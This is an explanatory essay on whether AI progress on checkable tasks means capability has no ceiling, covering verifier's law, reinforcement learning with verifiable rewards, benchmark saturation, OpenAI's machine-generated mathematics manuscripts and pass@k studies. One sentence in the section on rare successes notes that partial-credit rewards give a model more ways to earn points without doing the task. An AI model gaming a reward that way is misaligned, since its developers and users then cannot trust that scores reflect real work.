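# Does AI progress on well-defined tasks mean there is no ceiling? The argument, the case for a plateau, and what saturated benchmarks can show

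## The claim, and what "no ceiling" can mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress mostly with tests. One group publishes a set of problems with answers, and other groups score their systems by the share they get right. AI systems now solve nearly every popular test of this kind. Some people argue from this record that if AI ends up solving whatever people can define and score, then perhaps nothing prevents it from solving everything else, and its capability has no ceiling. Others expect progress to level off, or expect another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest like those the field has had before.

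Ronak Upadhyaya, in *Moneyball, Moore's Law, and the Inevitability of AI Progress*, puts the claim about as strongly as anyone. He wrote after OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles on which making language models larger had brought diminishing returns. He concluded that current methods will in time exhaust any formal evaluation, and that with enough money and research effort they "can effectively optimize toward any well-defined objective". He compares the AI industry to AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by turning the rules of the game into a target for training. Part of his case is about how people work toward a shared goal. Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, became a goal that a whole industry organised itself around, and when one way of improving chips failed, engineers found another. Upadhyaya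 thinks benchmarks now give the AI industry such a goal.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reaches a similar claim by a different route in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, he argues, the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether a programmer could write the job out as explicit steps, as with typing and bookkeeping. With neural networks, programmers instead state an objective, and training searches for a network that meets it. Karpathy therefore asks whether an AI system can practise the job. On his account, this requires that the system can start over after each attempt, that it can make a great many attempts, and that some automatic process can reward each one. Where these conditions hold, training can make a network work extremely well, possibly better than the top experts. Where they fail, progress has to come from imitation or, "fingers crossed",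 from generalisation. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* puts the same idea more briefly in its "verifier's law", which says that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

### Well-defined tasks and checkable tasks

Upadhyaya writes of well-defined objectives and Karpathy of verifiable tasks, and the difference matters more than it seems to at first.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave AI its name, called a problem well defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid. Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), asked for "some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". He added that in one sense all such problems are trivial, because a machine can try every possible answer until one passes. But a test for success doesn't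 make a task easy, because the search can take too long. Minsky estimated that a full search of chess would involve about 10^120 move choices, and that even a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy would need impossibly long to finish it.

A *well-defined task*, then, is one whose goal someone can state in advance and whose success a rule can decide, however long the rule takes to apply. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. Finding out whether it prolongs life would take decades. The goal is clear, since researchers could randomly assign people to the diet or to their usual food and compare the number of deaths. But a system that learns from thousands of attempts can't practise on this task, because each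 trial takes decades to give one verdict on one proposal.

A *checkable task* is a well-defined task whose answers someone can check quickly, cheaply and reliably. The *checker* is the program, answer key or judge that determines whether an attempt succeeded. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems.

People can make more tasks checkable by doing work beforehand. A competition math problem becomes checkable once somebody has worked out and recorded the answer. Reading a long program for errors is tedious, but once someone has written good test cases, a computer can judge any new version in seconds.

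Almost all benchmarks come from this class. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that virtually all the popular ones of the past ten years have agreed answers and fast, reliable checking, and that a benchmark without these would have struggled to become popular. So the long record of solved benchmarks is good evidence about checkable tasks but very little evidence about other tasks. It supports Karpathy's claim better than Upadhyaya's wording. Upadhyaya does set a limit, the "Polanyi boundary", named after Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Abilities such as literary creativity and scientific intuition lie beyond it and may resist any formal metric. The diet trial is within that boundary, but practice still doesn't help with it.

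### Four meanings of "no ceiling"

A person who says that AI has no ceiling may mean any of four things.

The most modest is that *no test stays unsolved*, meaning that AI systems will eventually score near the top of any benchmark people publish. One can believe this and expect little else to follow. Karpathy himself lost trust in benchmarks during 2025. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he writes that benchmarks are checkable almost by construction, so AI companies can build training exercises that closely resemble them. He also asks what it would look like to crush every benchmark and still not have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most mental work.

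A second meaning is that there is *no stop at human level*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed part of this view in November 2024 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). His instinct was that there is "no ceiling below the level of humans", because humans can understand the patterns in question, so it must be possible to do so. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses the human brain as a more exact existence proof. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first thirty years of life (about a billion seconds). It learns from the data of one lifetime. Its learning algorithm takes up less than 100 megabytes, since it has to fit in the genome, and evolution found it with less than 10^45 operations of search. Erdil judged in March 2025 that, for most tasks, AI developers could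 already match the brain in everything but the algorithm.

This shows that human-level performance on any cognitive task is physically possible with a moderate amount of hardware. It doesn't show when anyone will find a good enough algorithm, or whether machines will go further. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that engineers can speed up a digital system, copy it with all it has learned, and pool the experience of many copies, none of which can be done with brains. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems. Amodei is more guarded and expects the room for improvement above the human level to vary by field. Biology seems to him to have a lot of room, since each specialist understands only a small part of it, but people may already be close to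 the best possible performance at settling conflicts with one another.

The third meaning, *no plateau in the coming years*, is a claim about timing. A plateau is a long period in which capability improves little, whatever the cause. Progress could stall in 2028 for lack of money or ideas, then resume fifteen years later and take AI past the human level. That would be a plateau even though the human level was no barrier. AI could also pass the human level soon and stop improving a little above it. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might last at least until the end of the decade, but also that the current approach might reach its natural limits by then.

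Hardly anyone defends the fourth meaning, *no limit in principle*. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies the mathematics of runaway growth in AI, including equations in which capability goes to infinity by a fixed date, but Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this would really happen. He lists several limits at which growth could stop. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would meet chaotic systems it could not predict. Lower limits include the energy of a single star, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information missing from the training data. Growth might also stall before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

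Genewein and colleagues likewise hold that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they describe a formal upper bound. The bound uses a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach its score from below. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to the idea of an endless scale. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimal value. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, since at some point further polishing hardly matters. Towell thinks the post is mostly wrong but agrees that intelligence is not a quantity like height.

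Chess has a ceiling, but it is far above the human level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and later programs have left human players far behind. Yet the rules allow only finitely many positions, and each is a win, a draw or a loss under best play. No intelligence can do better than perfect play, even though nobody has been able to compute it. A perfect player could still lose if it started without a queen, which illustrates Ord's point that an optimal reasoner could be beaten at an unbalanced game. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, an attentive child already plays perfectly, so the ceiling is at the human level. We can therefore infer little about how much better a task could be done from how well people do it.

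### The argument in four premises

Few people set the whole argument out in one place. Put together from its holders' statements, it comes to this:

1. AI systems come to solve any checkable task that has a solution.
2. The tasks that matter are checkable, or gains on checkable tasks transfer to them.
3. Rising scores show rising capability.
4. The inputs to AI progress (computing power, data, money, research) keep growing.

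Conclusion: AI capability will keep rising in the work that matters, past the human level and without a plateau in the coming years.

The claim that no test stays unsolved rests almost entirely on premise 1. It also depends slightly on premise 4, since Upadhyaya promises success only "given sufficient investment of resources and research effort".

AI can surpass the human level in general only if premise 2 holds, because so much of what people do can't easily be checked. Early in 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about upheavals such as war. The other half was about tasks that nobody can readily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a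 novel. He is almost sure that AI will manage these too, because he already sees substantial generalisation to them from tasks that can be verified. Karpathy's "fingers crossed" is the same premise, held with less confidence. He may have grown more hopeful since. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a second-hand account of a later talk, he thinks everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

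Premise 3 is relevant because the evidence that AI is nearing or passing the human level consists largely of scores. Ord gives an example in which even an unlimited score would prove less than it seems to. The research organisation METR reports a system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. If a system's time horizon rose to infinity, it would be perfectly reliable at computer tasks of the kind METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning from experience, which those tasks do not test.

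How much of premise 4 the argument needs depends on what "no ceiling" means. For AI to pass the human level some day, the inputs have to be sufficient by some date. The stronger claim that AI won't plateau in the coming years needs all four premises, and needs the inputs to grow now. Genewein and colleagues estimate the recent growth rate by multiplying three trends. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms, by ten billion. They don't treat this as a forecast of capability, because diminishing returns could turn exponential growth in the inputs into slow, linear gains.

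Even taken together, the four premises do not show that there is no limit in principle, because they concern finite systems with finite inputs. The conclusion does not depend on that claim.

Even if the argument fails, progress may not plateau. If premise 2 is false and gains do not transfer, people may still write answer keys and test suites for more and more kinds of work. If premise 3 is false, the scores can mislead in either direction, and capability might be rising faster than they suggest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stops growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year. If one method fails on a checkable task, another may succeed, as o3 did on ARC-AGI-1 by using more computation for each answer.

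Predictions of a limit have gone wrong this way before. Erdil cites an influential 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. That was a reasonable view of the software of the time, but deep learning made it obsolete within a decade.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) defends wide uncertainty in both directions. He writes that physics explains why neither a taller tower nor a hot-air balloon will reach the moon, but no such law is known for language models. There are only limits that people have predicted, and models have passed some that he predicted himself. But passing a few predicted limits does not show that no larger obstacle lies ahead. A forecaster in the 1960s who extrapolated from NASA's first decade would have expected a base on the moon, and could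 not have known that the agency's share of the federal budget was about to halve. Carlini still suspects that something fundamental will get in the way of exponential growth, though he admits he has no idea what. He suggests that people who are more certain name in advance one specific thing that language models will never do, and agree to change their minds if a model does it.

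## How training turns a checkable task into a solved one

The first premise, that AI systems come to solve any checkable task that has a solution, is supported by more than good scores. AI developers have two ways of using a checker to get better answers, and how these work explains why progress has been fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the premise its best-known form in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Besides predicting that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, Wei's law makes a claim about effort: the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The essay also circulates under the more modest title "verifier's rule", for instance in a repost by LimX Dynamics, a robotics company. Wei lists five conditions:

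1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. A computer can verify many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The checker can rank solutions to the same problem, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

Most benchmarks fail the fifth condition because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei doesn't think this matters much, since averaging the results over many problems gives a score that can rise gradually. Failing the second condition is more serious. Fact-checking every statement in an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it.

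The law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Nobody can find a proof of a false statement, even if a computer can check each attempt in a second. The phrase is also ambiguous. If it means that a correct answer exists, the law is a bold claim, because an existing answer can still be extremely hard to find. If it means that AI can find the answer with practical computers and methods, the law is close to a tautology, that AI will solve whatever AI can solve. Wei does make a prediction that could turn out wrong, since he believes that within "the next few years" AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

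### Learning from many attempts

The main training method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Developers begin with a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so that it can at least produce plausible attempts. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at the same problem. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
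2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's own reward. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The program therefore pushes three times as hard towards each success as away from each failure. Some versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

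Subtracting the mean gives unusual results more weight in training. If 7 of the 8 attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only +0.125, while the single failure would have −0.875. If all 8 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is one way training can fail even with a perfect checker.

A toy model shows how quickly these pushes can add up. Imagine a model with a single adjustable number θ, the logarithm of its odds of success. If its probability of success is *p*, then θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raising θ slightly increases the log-probability of a success at a rate of 1 − *p* and decreases that of a failure at a rate of *p*. Weighting these rates by the advantages and averaging over the group gives a push on θ of

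*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the program adds the whole amount to θ, the success rate rises from 25% to about 29%. If each later group succeeds at exactly the model's current rate, five updates bring it to about 50% and eighteen to about 90%. Real training runs are less regular, because a real model has billions of adjustable numbers and an update that helps with one problem can hurt with another. But a model that succeeds occasionally can already start improving.

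The checker judges only the finished attempt. If a failed attempt contains a good idea followed by an arithmetic slip, the program makes both less likely. Over many attempts, good ideas still become more likely, because they appear more often in the successes. This is why Wei asks for fast checks that can run in parallel. He thinks his law holds mainly because tasks with such checks allow a great many updates, each carrying a lot of information. He also thinks this speed explains why AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one. The fourth condition matters because the program makes whatever the checker accepts more likely, including wrong answers accepted by mistake.

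### Searching for a single answer

A checker can also guide a search without changing the model. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. A language model proposes candidate solutions, usually as computer programs, and the checker scores them. The system stores the better ones and gives them to the model as material for the next round, so improvements accumulate in the stored candidates.

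One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the small hexagons don't overlap or stick out, then measure the side of the large one. Since every valid arrangement gets a score, a search can keep one with a side of 3.99 over one with a side of 4.00 and build on it. The task also has a ceiling. A hexagon's area grows with the square of its side, so the large hexagon needs a side of at least √11, or about 3.32. The optimum is somewhat larger because the small hexagons can't fill a large one without gaps.

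In ordinary machine learning, researchers train a system on one set of problems and test it on another. If it does well only on the problems it trained on, it has "overfitted", which they count as a failure. Wei points out that this objection doesn't apply when someone wants the answer to one valuable unsolved problem. That problem is then both the training set and the test ("train=test!"), and a better arrangement of hexagons is an improvement even if the system can do nothing else. So AlphaEvolve is good evidence that AI can solve checkable tasks, but this kind of success gives little reason to expect success on other tasks.

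### Why the human level need not be a limit

A model that learns only by imitation gets no direct reward for doing better than its examples. In RLVR and in search, the checker scores an attempt without comparing it to what a person would have done, so an unfamiliar method that works scores as well as a familiar one.

The clearest early case is self-play. AlphaZero began with random moves and had no human games to copy. It played against itself, the rules determined the winner, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. Self-play also keeps the games at the right difficulty. A program learns very little from an opponent that always wins or always loses, but against a copy of itself it wins about as often as it loses. In the toy model above, the push *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = ½.

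Mathematics has no opponent, but its proofs can be checked unusually strictly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks every line of an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Most of the recent work uses the programming language Lean for this. Unlike an answer key, which only covers problems that somebody has solved, Lean can verify a valid proof of a statement that no human has proved, so a system can in principle keep practising beyond what people know.

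Until recently, running the checker took little work but preparing proofs for it took a lot, because experts had to translate them by hand. AI has changed that within months. In May 2026, Meta released a paper claiming to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but it was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In early September, a group of AI agents at Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. On 9 November, Anthropic researchers announced that they could now do this in 30 hours, about nine times faster. The startup Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. By 10 November there was also a formal proof that every odd number greater than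 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott first claimed that result in 2013, with an argument that eventually ran to more than 500 pages.

People discovered all of these proofs, and AI only translated them. The effect on premise 1 is indirect but large. When translation takes little work, a computer can check a written proof instead of experts, who may need years.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

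The largest body of evidence on new mathematics comes from OpenAI. In early August 2026, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results settle long-standing open problems or make substantial progress on them. According to Quartz (2026), all ten had complete Lean proofs. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

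The October release was far larger. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, announced a broad range of results from an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI's existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated (its models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart), so the company gave the model about 4,000 problems instead. The model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 "families", each of which may combine a main result with its consequences or with alternative proofs. Most followed one fixed procedure, at an average cost equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers roughly one of the problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them.

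OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because a sign error broke the argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

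How much of the release has passed a formal check depends on who is counting, and what:

- Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published on 29 November, relies on OpenAI's repository and gives about 42% of the main results.
- Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results.
- Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts two days after the release, or 22%.
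- Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

Some of the difference probably arises because some counts are of main results and others are of manuscripts. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs, so the share may also have grown since October. Still, by any of these counts, about half or more of the release came without a complete machine check.

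Readers have to rely on experts for the unchecked part, and the experts are working through it slowly. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field of number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Sutherland also doubts what OpenAI says about its method. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the work.

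Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone still has to judge whether that is the statement people care about. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have produced two separate proofs.

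A later result has led to a sharper dispute. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more solutions, including a proof that Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics, "exists", meaning that it has a rigorous construction. That is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

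Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, which OpenAI has not established. In late November the physicists released the remaining material. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit calls their assessments of OpenAI's related claims about theories closer to real particle physics highly incomplete. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because Woit disputes what the theorem amounts to and doesn't claim that its proof has a gap.

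The results also draw on human ideas. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that ten Balabans might have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no such foundation for the other half of the problem, which he guesses is "pretty far off". In the Navier-Stokes case, Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. So AI now proves things that no person had proved, but it often builds on people's work. OpenAI also didn't describe in its October announcement how it trained the model, so we can't tell from the announcement how much of the ability came from practice against a proof checker.

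### How fast the benchmarks fell

Scores on ordinary benchmarks have risen just as quickly. In July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a remark about how short the road there had been. In 2024 AI companies were still reporting scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Since then their models had saturated a high-school test called MATH, and after it the AIME, a competition for strong American students. Three harder tests show what has happened since their release:

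| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Best score near the start | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in real software so that the project's own tests pass | 1.96% (October 2023) | 93.9% (April 2026, "Verified" subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer questions by experts in many academic fields | Under 10% (January 2025) | 64.7% (April 2026, with tools) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems that have known answers | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) |

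Anthropic reported both April 2026 scores for its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, and newer systems may well have done better. The FrontierMath score is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two of the rows compare slightly different tests, because the makers of SWE-bench Verified and of the corrected FrontierMath set removed or repaired faulty problems, but repairs alone could not turn 5% into 97.6%. Humanity's Last Exam was not yet solved in April, but on all three tests the systems current at the start failed more than nine problems in ten.

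This is strong evidence for premise 1, and it fits what we would expect from the training methods. The problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 were meant to resist AI for a long time, but the test lasted only fourteen months.

### Which tasks get into the record

The published record still makes AI look more consistently successful than it is, because successes are more likely to be published than failures. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, it put the cost of each at less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In October OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, but it did not list the thousands its model had failed to solve. Sutherland wants the company to release those as well. Other researchers could then use them as a fixed set of targets and test whether the next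 model gets further.

A benchmark that relies on an answer key, like FrontierMath, has a different bias because it contains only mathematics that people can already do. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI gave another, unreleased model 4,000 mostly open problems, and it solved perhaps one in eleven. The two figures come from different models and very different problems, and one in eleven is a remarkable rate for questions that mathematicians had been unable to solve. But it is far below "nearly every test", even though both kinds of problem are checkable.

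The largest bias, which Wei himself points out, is that hard-to-check tests rarely become popular. The benchmark history he offers in support of his law therefore consists almost entirely of tests that suit it. Researchers want a test that they can run overnight on every new model and whose results nobody disputes, and those same properties make a task easy to train on.

Suppose that an economy consists of 100 kinds of task, 30 checkable and 70 not, and that AI can do 27 of the first group and 7 of the second. If benchmark designers draw only on the 30 checkable tasks, their tests will show AI succeeding at 90% of tasks, while the figure for the whole economy is 34%. Nobody could tell from these benchmarks if AI had stopped improving at the other 70. Designers do try to make checkable tasks hard, so the speed at which AI has solved hard benchmarks is a real finding about AI. But benchmarks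 get solved partly because designers choose checkable tasks for them.

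## Where optimisation stalls even when answers can be checked

A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, so it can check a proposed factorisation with one multiplication, but finding the primes from their product can take longer than anyone could wait. The factors of 10,403 are 101 and 103, which a person could find by trying small primes one after another. The security of much internet traffic relies on products of 617 digits, and there are more than 10^300 primes that could be one of the two factors. The best known methods are much faster than trying each prime, but they are still far too slow for numbers of this size.

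Factoring large numbers is a problem for premise 1, that AI systems eventually solve any checkable task that has a solution. Every product of large primes can be factored, and checking the factors is fast and exact. But no known training method makes finding them easy. A model could learn to carry out one of the known algorithms step by step, but it would be at least as slow as the algorithm.

Factoring is hard to optimise partly because a failed attempt reveals so little. A program that passes eight of its ten tests is probably closer to working than one that passes two, so training can build on it. But a guess that misses a prime factor by 2 fails just as a wild guess does, and as far as anyone knows it gives no useful hint about where to look next. Factoring therefore fails Wei's fifth condition, that the checker can rank solutions. Wei expected averaging over many problems to make up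 for this. With factoring, the average would rise as a model learned to handle numbers of five, ten or twenty digits, then level off with 617-digit numbers still far out of reach.

Computer scientists call a problem *computationally hard* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no method can solve large cases in practice. If factoring large numbers is hard in this sense, no amount of training or intelligence will make it easy on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that it is hard, and experts believe it mainly because decades of searching have not turned up a fast method. The belief covers only ordinary computers, since Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor quickly.

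AI might find better algorithms itself. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October release included theoretically faster ways to multiply matrices and whole numbers. Neither is practical yet, but very few people had expected any improvement for whole numbers.

We also can't infer much from hardness about typical cases or approximate answers. Finding the shortest route through thousands of towns is hard in general, yet delivery companies have software that finds routes close to the best. Hard problems are hard for people too, so hardness is no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level.

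### When successes are too rare to learn from

Most tasks people care about are not known to be hard in the way factoring seems to be. Training can still stall on them, because a model trained with RLVR learns mostly from its successful attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups contain a success. At 0.01%, only about 0.16% do, or one in 625. In the other groups every attempt fails, so the model learns nothing from them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model would have to learn from these rarely solved problems to get beyond what it can already solve.

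In the previous section's toy model, a success rate of 25% rose to 90% in eighteen updates. Starting from 1%, the same model needs about a hundred updates to reach 25%. Starting from 0.01%, it needs roughly 10,000 to reach 1%. Starting from exactly zero, it never improves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model (the model before this training) can't produce any correct answers.

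Some versions of the method do learn from failures. They give each failed attempt a reward of −1 and do not subtract the mean, so a group of failures makes those answers less likely. This helps if there are only a few plausible answers to eliminate, but it is useless when there are 10^300 candidate primes.

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts, but at a success rate of 0.01%, a model needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers have three better options.

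One remedy is to grade the problems by difficulty, so that the model always practises on some that it can sometimes solve. Cai and colleagues sort problems by how many attempts a model needs before its first success. They then train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems near the edge of what it can do, and return to ordinary RLVR on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They run this cycle three times. Across five models, their method raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the method depends on having a teacher. A small model can learn from a larger one, but the strongest model may have no one to supply worked solutions to a problem that nobody has solved.

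Developers can also give partial credit for progress. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites experiments in which such rewards strengthened rare behaviours that all-or-nothing rewards did not. But developers have to know what counts as progress, and nobody knows that for factoring. Partial credit also gives a model more ways to earn points without doing the task.

The third option is a better base model. If a model with more knowledge succeeds 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, RLVR can improve it from there. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many settings, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already covers the desired answers well. Progress then depends less on the checker and more on the earlier training, which requires large amounts of data and computing power.

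### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR, when it works, teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the base model sets a ceiling on what RLVR can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if only one of 256 attempts succeeds, so it comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all.

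They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as *k* grew. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion adjustable numbers, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@256, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
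|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the practised problems more than quadrupled, but the share of them that the model could solve at all fell. On new problems, about four fifths of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, while most of the loss in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, came later. On the thirty problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

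Accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. Its accuracy is 6%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but, as a side effect, lowers the rate on B to 0.01%. Accuracy is now 45%, but the model has only a 2.5% chance of solving B in 256 attempts.

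Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR in its current form stays within the limits of the base model. By contrast, they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised results at every *k*.

How much this matters depends on whether a checker is available when someone uses the model. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems whose solutions a program can check without an answer key, such as a coding task with its own tests, from problems that require a key. For the coding task, 256 attempts by the base model may be enough, since the tests can identify one that works. For a competition problem without a key, nobody knows which of the 256 answers is right, so accuracy on a single attempt is what counts. Better reliability is therefore a real gain, and it could account for much of the rise in benchmark scores even if Yue and colleagues are right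 about the ceiling.

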